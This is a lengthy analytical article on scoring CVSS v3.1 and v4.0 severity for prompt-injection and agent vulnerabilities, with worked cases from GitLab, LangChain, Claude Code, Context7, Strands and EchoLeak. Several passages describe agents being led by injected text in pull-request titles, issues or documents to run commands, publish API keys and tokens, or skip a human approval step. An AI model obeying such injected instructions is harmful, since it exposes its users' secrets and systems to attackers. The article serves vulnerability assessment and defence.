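Vendors that sell an assistant to many firms usually give each firm its own share of the service, called a tenant. Suppose an employee of a rival firm uses a bug to read letters belonging to Mara's firm. The right Scope value depends on how the vendor separates the tenants.

The simplest way to separate customers' documents is to keep them all in one database and label each with a customer number. The vendor's program compares the label with the customer number of the person asking. A bug in this comparison leaves Scope Unchanged, because one program controls access for every customer. Each firm may have an administrator who decides what its staff can read, but that administrator uses the vendor's access controls and is not a separate authority.

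The Scope value is less clear when a vendor gives each customer a separate database with its own password. FIRST counts a component that works solely for one application as part of that application's scope, which supports a value of Unchanged. But FIRST also recognises a Scope change when someone has created "an artificial boundary" between components for security reasons, and the separate databases may exist for that purpose. A scorer could defend either value but should explain which rule they applied.

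The case for scoring Scope as Changed is much clearer if each customer has a complete copy of the assistant, with its own accounts and rules, in its own virtual machine. Suppose a shared gateway signs people in and directs them to the right copy, and a bug in the gateway lets the rival's employee into the copy that belongs to Mara's firm. A fix would change the gateway, but the harm is to the firm's copy, which has its own access rules. The gateway also has no feature that lets one firm's staff into another firm's copy. According to FIRST's guidance on distributed systems, Scope changes when a flaw in an authentication service, such as this gateway, harms components under a different authority.

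This Scope change raises the score from 6.5 to 7.7 if the rival's employee can only read the letters, and from 8.1 to 9.6 if the employee can also alter them (Integrity High). The vendor's design can therefore determine whether a leak between customers is rated Critical.

### Output that attacks another user's browser

An assistant can also harm another user through what it writes. Suppose the firm's assistant posts summaries to an internal web page. An employee submits a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant copies a malicious script from it into a summary. When Mara opens the page, her browser runs the script.

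This supports Scope Changed only because FIRST counts the browser as a component with its own security scope. The flaw is in the assistant's program, which should have removed the script before displaying the summary. If the script can read and alter some data in Mara's browser, the score is 5.4, compared with 4.6 for Scope Unchanged.

The next table compares the designs. All the attacks work over a network, have low complexity and need an ordinary login. Only the browser attack needs another user to act.

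| Design | Impact (C, I, A) | Better-supported Scope and score | With the other Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index without a permission filter | High, None, None | Unchanged, 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Tenants separated by a customer number | High, None, None | Unchanged, 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Tenants with separate copies and access rules | High, None, None | Changed, 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Script in another user's browser | Low, Low, None | Changed, 5.4 | 4.6 |

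A summary that only gives Mara false information may mislead her, but it doesn't harm her browser, which displays it normally. The effect belongs under Integrity, with Scope Unchanged.

A flaw in HCL Software's AION falls between these two cases. According to its GCVE record, an indirect prompt injection could put HTML into output that AION displayed to users. HCL marked Scope as Unchanged and scored the flaw 4.3. If the injected HTML altered how the page behaved, FIRST's browser example favours Changed, which would raise the score to 5.0. The description mentions only possible "unintended behavior or security impact", so the effect on the browser is uncertain.

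HCL's other values are also questionable. It rated Confidentiality Low and Integrity None, although injected HTML more obviously alters a page than reveals anything. It set User Interaction to None, but someone has to view the output. A vector with Scope Changed, User Interaction Required, and Confidentiality and Integrity both Low would score 5.4.

The browser is sometimes the vulnerable component rather than a second component. In August, Microsoft disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Edge for iOS that let an attacker deceive users with false content. Microsoft scored it 5.4, with Scope Unchanged, which is reasonable because the browser itself needed the fix.

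### GitLab's conflicting records

GitLab's staff handbook page *CVSS Calculation* calls the company's own calculator the "single-source-of-truth" for CVSS scores. The calculator turns answers to a set of questions into a score and a suggested reward, but it determines the reward for leaks of customers' personal data separately, outside CVSS. Even with a shared calculator, GitLab has published different Scope values for similar flaws.

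CVE-2026-96893, the October flaw, let one user trigger commands in other users' names. GitLab scored it as a network attack of low complexity that requires an ordinary login and user interaction. GitLab marked Scope as Unchanged and rated Confidentiality and Integrity as High and Availability as None.

The ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.8064. With Scope Unchanged, Impact is 5.177 and Exploitability is 2.068. Their sum is 7.245, which rounds up to 7.3. With Scope Changed, Impact rises to 5.758 and Exploitability to 2.268. Their sum, multiplied by 1.08, is 8.668, which rounds up to 8.7.

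GitLab's choice of Unchanged scope is well supported. A fix would change how GitLab assembles the agent's instructions, and GitLab's permission system covers both the attacker's account and the victim's. The two High impact ratings already account for what the attacker can do in someone else's name. A Changed rating would require evidence that the commands harmed something outside GitLab's control, such as a separate computer that GitLab's users had no legitimate way to reach. The description mentions no such harm.

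CVE-2024-3303, the flaw that exposed private issues, dates from February 2025. GitLab described it as a way to extract the issues' contents through prompt injection. GitLab's permissions govern who can read a private issue, so Unchanged is again the better value for Scope. Scope is the same whether the contents went to another GitLab user or, as in EchoLeak, to an outsider.

GitLab scored CVE-2024-3303 at 6.4, which would rise to 7.7 with Scope Changed. According to GCVE, GitLab rated Integrity High, although the public description mentions only disclosure. Changing Integrity to None would lower the score to 4.8, a larger shift than changing Scope. NVD's entry (*CVE-2024-3303*, 2025) gives 5.7, with Integrity None and Attack Complexity Low instead of High. Both GitLab and NVD marked Scope as Unchanged.

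When GitLab (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-4868 in May, it took the opposite view of Scope and marked it as Changed. The flaw, which GitLab scored 8.2, could let a logged-in user run certain AI workflows under another user's identity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4868* (2026) lists the weakness as CWE-639, an access control failure in which a user reaches someone else's data or account by supplying an identifier. So this was an ordinary identity bug in an AI feature, and GitLab didn't classify it as prompt injection.

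Unchanged is the better-supported value for Scope, and it lowers the score to 6.8. One possible reason for Changed is that the workflows ran on a separate program or computer, but GitLab's description identifies only a mistake about which user had started them. Using another person's identity doesn't change Scope by itself, as FIRST's SearchBlox example showed.

The Scope values also affect how the May and October flaws rank against each other:

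| Flaw | Published score | Both Unchanged | Both Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4868, workflows under another identity | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| CVE-2026-96893, commands in other users' names | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The May flaw has the higher published score, but the October flaw scores higher whenever both have the same Scope value. A customer who patched in order of published score would fix the May flaw first because of an unexplained difference in Scope.

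The same May release included a flaw that let an unauthorised person discover private projects. GitLab marked its scope as Unchanged and scored it 5.3, although it too exposed other people's information.

GitLab has also scored flaws in automated jobs inconsistently. In August, it scored a flaw 8.5 with Scope Changed because a developer could run jobs on a protected branch, a restricted part of a project's code, without the required permission. With Scope Unchanged, the score would have been 7.1. Later that month, GitLab published a flaw that let a developer run arbitrary commands in automated jobs through a Claude agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026) shows that GitLab marked this one Unchanged and scored it 7.3. If GitLab regarded the computers that run these jobs as a separate authority, the case for marking the second flaw Changed would seem at least as strong.

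### A leak between MCP clients

For these flaws, an affected user's program may be a component, but the user isn't. This matters for a flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for building MCP servers and clients. A server built with the toolkit could send one client's response to another client.

According to Docker's *CVE-2026-25536*, this happened when developers created a single server object and passed every client's requests through it. The mistake was most likely in servers that didn't keep a separate session for each client. The toolkit's developers fixed the problem in version 1.26.0.

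GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-25536* (2026) shows that GitHub marked Scope as Unchanged, Confidentiality as High and Integrity as Low, for a score of 7.1. This scoring makes sense if the harm was disclosure of data the server controlled. The server was responsible for sending each response to the right client and failed to do so.

The toolkit's description mentions only a leak, so Unchanged is the better-supported value unless someone shows that the flaw harmed a client. There is also a case for Changed, which would give 8.5. Each client is a program that may run on another company's computer under its own access rules. If an agent receives an answer meant for someone else and acts on it, the flaw may have harmed a second component. FIRST used similar reasoning when a DNS server gave false addresses to the machines that relied on it.

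Attack Complexity may matter just as much here. GitHub rated it Low but filed the flaw under CWE-362, the class for race conditions, which FIRST gives as an example of High complexity. A High rating would reduce the score to 5.9. Low may still be right for a busy server if an attacker can expect to receive other clients' data just by staying connected.

### Microsoft's severity scale

Some of the confusion about users may come from vendors' own severity scales, which can count harm to another user directly. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers prompt injections that let an attacker extract another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. Microsoft rates these flaws Critical if they need no user interaction and Important if they need some, such as a click.

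When Microsoft announced its AI severity classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, it already rated a manipulated response as more severe if other users saw it or if it influenced decisions about them. A response that only the attacker saw was out of scope, meaning that Microsoft didn't treat it as a security vulnerability.

A Critical rating on Microsoft's scale doesn't indicate whether CVSS Scope is Changed. Suppose a prompt injection lets one employee read a colleague's private messages through a shared assistant, without the colleague doing anything. Microsoft would rate this Critical. Under CVSS 3.1, with an ordinary login, Confidentiality High and Scope Unchanged, it scores 6.5, or Medium. Both ratings are correct, because only Microsoft's scale gives extra weight to harm to other users.

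Microsoft's categories can overlap. Microsoft has a separate entry for extracting another user's input to a model, which it rates Important if the input is confidential and Low if it isn't. Someone who uses prompt injection to obtain a colleague's confidential question could therefore cite one entry for a Critical rating and another for Important.

SearchLeak doesn't fit the table neatly either. It needed a click, which suggests a rating of Important, but Microsoft rated it Critical. Microsoft calls the table a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the rating may reflect its judgement of this particular attack.

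Another Microsoft classification, for online services in general, distinguishes between users and tenants. An injection that gives an attacker greater privileges in a different tenant is Critical, while one that does so within the same tenant is Important. This is closer to the idea behind Scope, but a scorer still can't translate Critical into Changed, because all that separates two tenants may be a customer number that one program checks.

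## Scoring extracted credentials

When a prompt injection makes an agent reveal a password or key, scorers disagree about how much of what the attacker does next should count toward the score. FIRST's user guide for CVSS version 3.1 addresses this with two examples in which an attacker learns the password for root, the administrator account.

In the first example, anyone on the internet can make a web server reveal the password by sending it a simple request. FIRST scores this 7.5, with Confidentiality High and no other impact. The attacker might later run commands as root, but the description doesn't show that they can reach a login prompt, so "Impact should stop there". In the second example, someone with an ordinary account on a computer can make the operating system reveal the password. That person can log out and log back in as root, so FIRST rates all three impacts High and scores the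 flaw 7.8.

The scores are close only because the second attack needs local access and an account, which makes it harder to start. If the web server's attacker also had access to a login prompt and could log in as root, that flaw would score 9.8, an increase of 2.3 points.

FIRST doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the login, but the exploitability metrics, at least, must support it. In the second example, the analyst infers the login from the account the attacker already has. Scope is Unchanged in both examples.

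### How far to follow a key

For an agent's credentials, this reasoning gives four steps:

1. Identify what leaked and whether it still works.
2. Check whether the attacker can reach a place that accepts it. A stranger can reach a cloud provider's login service from anywhere, but perhaps not a database inside an office network.
3. Find out what the credential permits there, and count only what the attacker couldn't do before.
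4. Compare the authority that governs that place with the one that governs the vulnerable component. Scope is Changed if they differ and the component gave its users no path there.

If the second or third step has no clear answer, the scorer should count only the loss of confidentiality. The table applies the steps to a low-complexity network attack that needs no login or user action.

| What leaked | What the attacker can confidently do | Impact (C, I, A) | Scope | Score |
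|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential system prompt (the developer's instructions) with no secrets in it | Read the instructions | Low, None, None | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| A token that expires before the attacker sees it | Nothing | None, None, None | Unchanged | 0 |
| A cloud key with unknown permissions | Possess the key | High, None, None | Unchanged | 7.5 |
| A cloud key that a tester used to change files which the agent also lets its users change | Read and change those files | High, High, None | Unchanged | 9.1 |
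| A cloud key that a tester used to change files that none of the agent's features reach | Read and change those files | High, High, None | Changed | 10.0 |

A token that expires in a few minutes is still a working credential. If the attacker has to rush to use it before it expires, Attack Complexity may be High, which lowers a score of 7.5 to 5.9. In the last two rows, Availability stays at None even if the attacker can delete the files, because FIRST counts deleted data under Integrity and uses Availability only for the operation of the service.

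Some published scores follow FIRST's web server example closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw in 2025 that let attackers use injected text to send data from a developer's computer. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) gives it a score of 7.5, with the same vector as the web server example. Anthropic's initial rating was 7.1, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*.

Scorers disagreed much more about a similar flaw in June 2026. Arawa's *Claude Code* (2026) lists files, environment variables and command output among the data an attacker could extract. Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, often contain keys. Intruder shows a v3.1 score of 9.1, with Confidentiality and Integrity both High, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) has a draft score of 5.3. Both vectors have Scope Unchanged. Changing Integrity to None lowers the 9.1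 to 7.5, then requiring user interaction lowers it to 6.5, and then setting Attack Complexity to High gives Red Hat's 5.3.

The description mentions only disclosure, so it doesn't support an Integrity rating of High. A leaked key could let the attacker alter something elsewhere, but a High rating on that basis would require evidence of where the key works and what it permits.

### When a chain may have one score

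When scorers combine flaws that an attacker exploits in sequence, they must list each flaw's individual score beside the chained score. In FIRST's example, flaw B lets an attacker without an account run code over a network, with minor effects, but only if a local user takes part. Flaw A lets anyone with an ordinary local account take over the computer. Under the CVSS formulas, B scores 6.3 and A scores 7.8.

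Exploiting B gives the stranger the local access that A requires. FIRST therefore describes the chain using B's exploitability metrics and A's impact metrics, which gives 8.8. Both flaws in the example have a Scope of Unchanged, so FIRST doesn't explain which value to use when they differ.

Logging in with a stolen key usually isn't a chain of this kind, because the service that accepts the key is working correctly and there is no second flaw. The scorer has to decide whether to count the login as part of the first flaw's impact.

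Suppose Mara's assistant reveals the password to its own database, which accepts connections only from the office network. The leak scores 7.5. If a flaw in the firm's remote-access program lets strangers onto that network, they can use the password to read and change the database. A chained score of 9.1 is then reasonable, with Scope Unchanged because the database serves only the assistant. But the assistant's record should still show 7.5, since a customer without that remote-access program is exposed only to the leak.

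### LangChain: 9.3 or 8.2

LangChain is an open-source framework for building agents. In December 2025, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in how it saves data as text and loads it again. LangChain marks its own objects in the saved text with a reserved label, but its saving functions didn't escape that label when it appeared in ordinary data. LangChain could therefore load an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

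One kind of object represents a secret, and by default the loading function replaced it with the value of an environment variable. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), describes parts of a model's response as the most common route for the attack, because prompt injection can control them.

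The attacker could obtain a secret without seeing the program's output. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found that the loader could create an object that immediately sent a secret in a web request to a destination the attacker chose. This supports rating Confidentiality High, though it doesn't show what the attacker could do with the secret.

GitHub issued the record with the same base vector as EchoLeak, including Scope Changed, Confidentiality High and Integrity Low, for a score of 9.3.

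The maintainers give three "key severity factors": programs that trust their own saved data are vulnerable, the old default setting allowed secrets to leak, and prompt injection can control parts of the model's response. These factors help explain the exploitability metrics and the Confidentiality rating, but not the Scope or Integrity values, because none of them identifies a component under another authority or explains what the attacker can alter.

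NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025) changes only Scope, to Unchanged, which gives a score of 8.2. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* uses the same vector as GitHub. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, which MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) lists at 8.6. CVELogic's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* assesses the JavaScript flaw differently, with values that give 9.1.

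| Assessment | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python version, GitHub and Red Hat | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| Python version, NVD | Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| JavaScript version, GitHub | Changed | None | 8.6 |
| JavaScript version, second assessment | Unchanged | High | 9.1 |
| Either version, counting only the leak | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |

When added to the leak alone, an Integrity rating of Low raises the published score by 0.7, and a Scope change raises it by 1.1. The Python flaw needs both to reach Critical. The second JavaScript assessment reaches Critical without a Scope change because it rates Integrity High.

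Low is a reasonable Integrity rating because the attacker can create LangChain objects with chosen values, and some of these objects may change files. Red Hat's explanation describes arbitrary code execution, which would normally justify High for all three impacts and a score of 9.8 even with Scope Unchanged. But Cyata hadn't found a way to run code through the loading function alone. The program would also have to use the loaded object to fill in a template. CISA judged the technical impact partial, which also fits Low better.

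Unchanged is the better-supported value for Scope. A library belongs to the scope of the program that includes it, as in FIRST's OpenSSL example, and that program had access to the environment variables. The stolen keys may open accounts at other companies with their own access rules, but counting those accounts assumes that the attacker can log in and that the keys allow harmful actions.

The published 9.3 doesn't fit well whether a scorer counts the use of extracted cloud keys or only the effects on the LangChain program itself. A scorer could justify counting the use of the keys because FIRST wants a reasonable worst case for libraries, many LangChain programs hold powerful cloud keys, and cloud services are easier to reach than the login prompt in the web server example. But that scorer should then rate Integrity High as well, which with a Scope change gives 10.0. Counting only the effects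 on the LangChain program gives NVD's 8.2.

### Agents in GitHub workflows

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) described attacks on three agents that run in GitHub workflows, as nnU-Net's agent did. One was Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). An outsider could put instructions in a pull request's title that made the agent run commands and publish the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token in its review.

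Google's Gemini CLI Action similarly posted its own key in a public comment. Guan bypassed the environment variable filter, secret scanner and network firewall of GitHub's Copilot agent. That attack required someone to assign the agent an issue containing hidden instructions, so User Interaction should be Required.

The vendors rated these findings differently. Anthropic rated its flaw Critical, with a score of 9.4. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337, but Guan gives no score for it. GitHub first closed the report as Informative, a label for findings that it didn't consider a significant risk. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem an "architectural limitation". Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE record or public advisory.

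Anthropic originally scored its flaw 9.3. According to Lyons, Guan first showed only that the agent would run commands. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal credentials, and after Guan demonstrated that it could, Anthropic raised the score to 9.4 and paid him $100. LangChain's finder received $4,000 for a flaw scored 9.3. An update in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covers the fixes but mentions no further change in the rating.

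Anthropic published its scores without a vector or a CVSS version. If both are v3.1 base scores, 9.3 is possible only with Scope Changed and 9.4 only with Scope Unchanged. Anthropic would then have switched Scope from Changed to Unchanged after learning that the attack could steal keys to other systems. That would be surprising, and both scores are also possible in v4.0, so they aren't good evidence for either Scope value.

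The four steps give a wide range of scores for this attack. The leaked keys justify a High Confidentiality impact. The commands could also alter or disrupt the temporary machine running the workflow, which suggests Low for Integrity and Availability. Privileges Required is Low because the attacker needs a GitHub account. With Scope Unchanged, the score is 7.6.

The score also depends on what the GitHub token permits. The attacker can reach GitHub, because the attack starts there. If the token can change the project's code and still works when the attacker obtains it, Integrity is High. Scope is also Changed, because GitHub's access rules govern the code and the review agent has no feature that lets contributors change the code. The score is then 9.9. If the token can only read public code, the score stays at 7.6. Guan recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, which would also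 limit the effects a scorer could attribute to a stolen token.

The Anthropic key is harder to score. A thief could use it to run up the project's bill, but the three impact metrics don't measure financial loss.

The score also depends on configuration. Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows started by pull requests from outsiders' forks, though some projects allow access. FIRST would assume the permissive setting if it is reasonable, but not if it conflicts with the vendor's documented guidance. Anthropic's documentation now warns users to run the agent only on trusted pull requests. The warning followed Guan's report, so it doesn't justify lowering the score for the original finding, but a vendor could use such a warning to argue for a lower score for a later finding.

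GitHub later gave a Gemini tool a CVSS score of 10.0, but for a different flaw from the one Guan found. GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes a way to run code by bypassing the program's checks on trusted folders and permitted tools.

### Is the harm from a stolen key predictable?

Guan argues that an agent has access to secrets "because it needs them to do its job". An attacker who steals a credential meant for another system can predictably use it to get into that system. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that a token stolen through prompt injection can do the same damage as one stolen through an ordinary software flaw. On this view, a score that counts only the leak omits access to the other system, which is the main reason an attacker wants the credential.

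A real attack supports this argument. In February 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, attackers put instructions in an issue title, which was read by an agent that sorted issues for Cline, a coding tool. They stole a token for publishing packages on npm, a public software registry, and released an unauthorised package. The damage at the registry actually occurred. Scope was Changed because npm has its own access rules and sorting issues doesn't involve publishing software.

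The opposing argument is that a base score should count only established outcomes, and that an agent's need for a key doesn't establish what a thief can do with it. The key might have expired, work only from certain addresses or permit very little. The Next Web's comparison with ordinary flaws also supports this argument, because FIRST's example of a web server that reveals a password through an ordinary flaw scores only 7.5.

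FIRST's rule supports the second argument when the key's reach is unknown. But a scorer can establish harm without demonstrating it on anyone's project. If a vendor's documentation shows that a service accepts the key from anywhere and lets its holder change code, the scorer can be confident of that harm.

The case for scoring Scope as Changed can also be weaker when the effect on another system is predictable. If an agent holds a key so that its users can edit files in a cloud account, the agent already gave users access to those files, so a thief's edits count as an Integrity impact with Scope Unchanged.

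Customers can account for the importance of their keys in the Environmental score. FIRST advises them to set the Confidentiality Requirement to High for any system that stores login credentials unencrypted, including in scripts or source code. Doing so raises the web server's score from 7.5 to 9.3 and NVD's LangChain score from 8.2 to 9.6, without changing Scope or assuming that the attacker logs in anywhere.

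## Rescoring the same findings in CVSS v4.0

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, has no Scope metric. Instead, scorers rate harm inside the vulnerable system separately from harm outside it, which can change a score a lot. Three of the prompt injection records that GCVE lists have scores in both versions:

| Flaw | v3.1 score | v4.0 score | Where the v4.0 vector puts the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
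| Context7, CVE-2026-75130 | 9.0, Critical | 6.4, Medium | Subsequent systems only |
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | 8.8, High | 8.7, High | Vulnerable system only |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | 8.1, High | 9.2, Critical | Vulnerable system only |

The two CVSS versions rank these flaws in opposite orders. The same organization scored each flaw under both versions (VulnCheck for Context7 and MoviePilot, Amazon for Strands), so the differences don't come from a change of scorer.

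### Six impact ratings in place of Scope

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) rates the effects on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (VC, VI and VA) separately from those on subsequent systems (SC, SI and SA), meaning any others that the attack harms. Each rating is High, Low or None. A v4.0 vector therefore shows where the harm was greater. In v3.1, a scorer who marked Scope as Changed rated whichever component suffered more, and the vector didn't show which one that was.

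The scorer draws the boundary around a "system of interest", roughly a set of software with one coherent function and one set of security policies. As in v3.1, something that works only for another system is part of that system. FIRST's example is a database that serves only a smart speaker.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the old boundary examples but relabels them. An escape from a virtual machine harms both the virtual machine and its host. An application that already gives its users restricted access to shared resources has a valid path to them, so FIRST counts no harm to a subsequent system.

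That last example is now harder to apply, because the specification also assigns all harm outside the vulnerable system to SC, SI and SA. When Mara's assistant leaks letters from the mail server, a scorer would record the loss under VC if following the example, but under SC if following the specification. A Scope of Changed never lowered a v3.1 score for the same impact ratings, but recording harm under the subsequent system can lower a v4.0 score by more than two points.

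The guide is clearer about impersonation. If an attacker impersonates another user with the same privileges, FIRST counts an Integrity impact, because nobody can establish who did what. This supports an Integrity rating for GitLab's October flaw, in which commands ran under other users' names. Harm to people themselves counts only in a customer's Environmental score, and only if the flaw could predictably injure someone.

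### How version 4.0 calculates a score

Version 3.1 multiplies weights, but v4.0 scores come from a ranking by experts. The metrics that affect a score allow about 15 million combinations, too many to compare one by one, so FIRST's working group sorted them into 270 groups. A group is a combination of levels in five categories:

| Category | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction | 3 |
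| Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements | 2 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system, and how important its security is to the customer | 5 |
| Harm to subsequent systems | 3 |
| Whether attackers already exploit the flaw | 3 |

Multiplying the levels gives 270 groups of vectors. Experts compared vectors from different groups and judged which was more severe, and the working group turned their answers into a ranking with Elo, a method for rating chess players. Five of the working group's more than 30 members then marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the averages became the boundaries. The working group then spread the groups in each band over the scores available in that band.

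A published base score can fall into only 36 of the groups, because metrics that the scorer leaves out default to the worst case and only customers can use the top level for subsequent systems, which is for physical injury. The defaults also affect FIRST's advice about stored credentials. In v3.1, a customer could raise a score by setting the Confidentiality Requirement to High. In v4.0, this changes nothing because an unset requirement already counts as High.

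The most severe vector in a group gets the group's full score. For any other vector, the calculator subtracts a little, depending on how many steps the vector is below the top and how much lower the next group's score is. The code by FIRST and Red Hat (2023) calculates this reduction for each category and averages the results, skipping any category that has no lower group.

Because of that skipped step, a Low rating for a subsequent system often has no effect on the base score. If no subsequent rating is High and the flaw harms the vulnerable system, changing SC from None to Low leaves the score the same. FIRST wanted every change of value to move the score by at least 0.1 where possible, but the method doesn't achieve this here.

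CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* maps the levels directly to a severity band, without a numerical score, because people often misuse such scores.

The v4.0 scores below are original calculations using FIRST's method and group scores, except for the scores that publishers gave their own records and examples.

### Context7: from 9.0 to 6.4

VulnCheck described the Context7 attack in much the same way in both versions, as a low-complexity network attack that needs an ordinary login and another user's participation. In v3.1, VulnCheck set Scope to Changed and rated all three impacts High. In v4.0, it set VC, VI and VA to None, and SC, SI and SA to High. Both vectors represent the harm as being on the developer's machine and not in Context7.

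The v4.0 vector is in a group with a score of 6.5. Context7 is one step below the top of that group because the attack needs both a login and user interaction. In the category that covers those two requirements, the next group down scores 1.8 points less. One step out of four is a quarter of that difference, or 0.45, and averaging over the four categories that have a lower group gives 0.11. Subtracting 0.11 from 6.5 gives 6.39, which rounds to 6.4.

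The adjustment is tiny, so nearly all of the drop comes from the experts' ranking. The next table moves only the three High ratings in VulnCheck's v4.0 vector.

| System with the three High ratings | v4.0 score |
|---|---|
| Subsequent systems only (VulnCheck's choice) | 6.4, Medium |
| Vulnerable system only | 8.6, High |
| Both | 9.4, Critical |

Changing Scope from Unchanged to Changed raises this flaw's score from 8.0 to 9.0 in v3.1, but moving the same harm outside the vulnerable system lowers it from 8.6 to 6.4 in v4.0. Even an attack that needs no login or user interaction can't score above 7.9 if the only High impact ratings are for subsequent systems, so it can't be Critical. FIRST's guide explains how the working group used the experts' comparisons, but not why the experts ranked harm to subsequent systems so much lower.

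VulnCheck's boundary is better supported, because Context7 serves many agents rather than one exclusively. But Context7's MCP server may run on the developer's own machine, beside the agent. The machine might then be part of the vulnerable system, and the score would be 8.6. A developer who sees 6.4 should know that the attacker could still take credentials and delete files.

The value for Privileges Required is also open to question. In v4.0, FIRST generally disregards the need for an account that anyone can create, as long as attackers can give themselves privileges during the attack. If that applies to Context7, the value should be None, which raises the v4.0 score only to 6.5. The same change in v3.1 would give 9.6.

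Mara's two assistants also swap rank. In v3.1, the assistant with full access to her mail scored 8.2 and the one restricted to invoices scored 9.3. In v4.0, the full-access assistant scores 8.8 if the scorer follows the existing-path example and records the loss under VC. The restricted assistant scores 7.8 if the scorer records the stolen letters and the message sent in her name only under the mail server.

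### Strands Agents Tools: from 8.1 to 9.2

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, includes one that runs Python code on the agent's host and is supposed to get a person's approval first. Before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could make the agent skip approval and run an attacker's code. Amazon recorded no harm outside the vulnerable system in either CVSS version, so effects on other systems did not contribute to the score increase.

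The increase comes from Attack Complexity. In v3.1, Amazon set it to High, which lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.1. Version 4.0 splits the old metric in two, and Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting past defences. The new metric, Attack Requirements, is Present when success depends on conditions in the system's setup or operation, such as winning a race condition, and None otherwise. Amazon set Attack Complexity to Low and Attack Requirements to Present.

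Setting Attack Requirements to Present lowers the score by only 0.1, from 9.3 to 9.2. Amazon's description doesn't identify the requirement. If it is an optional setting, None may be the better value, because FIRST tells scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. Attack Complexity could arguably be High, since the approval step is a defence, but that also gives 9.2.

FIRST introduced the Attack Requirements metric partly because v3.1 gave the same penalty for having to win a race condition as for having to defeat a technical defence. In v4.0, a vector with either Attack Requirements Present or Attack Complexity High still gets the same score, because the v4.0 groups put both values on the same level.

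The split does help with injections that sometimes fail. According to FIRST, Attack Complexity no longer depends on the number of attempts, while Attack Requirements covers attacks that "may succeed only occasionally". The value Present therefore fits an injection that the model usually ignores. How much this lowers the score depends on the other metrics. For MoviePilot, which also requires user interaction, the score would fall from 8.7 to 7.7.

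Strands would also score 7.7 if a user had to give the agent the task that led it to the malicious prompt. Amazon set User Interaction to None, and the Critical rating depends on that choice.

### EchoLeak under both boundaries

Version 4.0 splits the Required value of User Interaction into Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary participation, such as viewing a web page that contains an attacker's script. Active covers specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a security warning. An employee who asks Copilot an ordinary question and unknowingly brings the attacker's email into the prompt fits Passive.

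The next table gives original v4.0 scores for EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3 and NVD scored 7.5 in v3.1. All the vectors have Attack Requirements None and a Low Integrity impact on Copilot, because the attack alters its answer.

| Where the scorer records the leak | High ratings | User Interaction None | User Interaction Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary, as a loss to Copilot | VC | 8.8 | 7.1 |
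| Outside it, as a loss to the mail and file services | SC | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| On both sides | VC and SC | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A scorer who thinks the attack crossed a boundary could therefore score it lower or higher than one who doesn't, depending on whether Copilot also suffered a serious loss. Arguably, it did, because the attacker could obtain earlier chat messages as well as retrieved documents. But if the chat contained nothing sensitive, the third row would count the same documents twice.

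The first row is the best supported because Copilot already gave the employee a path to the mail and files, the same reason that applied in v3.1. With User Interaction set to Passive, the score is 7.1, which happens to match the score from the better-supported v3.1 values.

Version 4.0 can also distinguish the final attack from Aim Labs' earlier one, in which the employee had to click a link. That click fits the Active value for User Interaction, but when the leak is scored as inside the boundary, Active lowers the score only from 7.1 to 7.0, so the vector shows the difference more clearly than the score does.

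### Leaked passwords and keys

The December 2023 copy of the v4.0 guide has an evident mistake in FIRST's example of a web server that reveals the root password. The text describes a serious loss of "Confidentiality only", but the vector has VC None and VA High, which would mean the server stopped working. The right values are VC High and VA None. The guide gives 8.8 as the score, but FIRST's method gives 8.7 for both the printed and corrected vectors.

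In v3.1, this leak scored 7.5, below the 7.8 for a local user who obtains the password and can log in as root. In v4.0, the local attack scores 8.5 and the leak scores higher, even though the scorer doesn't count any login.

The six ratings let a scorer rate the leak of an agent's key separately from the key's use. A leaked cloud key with unknown permissions is VC High and scores 8.7. If a tester used the key to read and change files that none of the agent's features reach, SC and SI are also High, and the score is 9.3. In v3.1, the scores were 7.5 and 10.0. Scorers still have to judge how far to follow a stolen key, but that choice now changes the score by 0.6 instead of 2.5.

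### XWiki and the remaining boundary question

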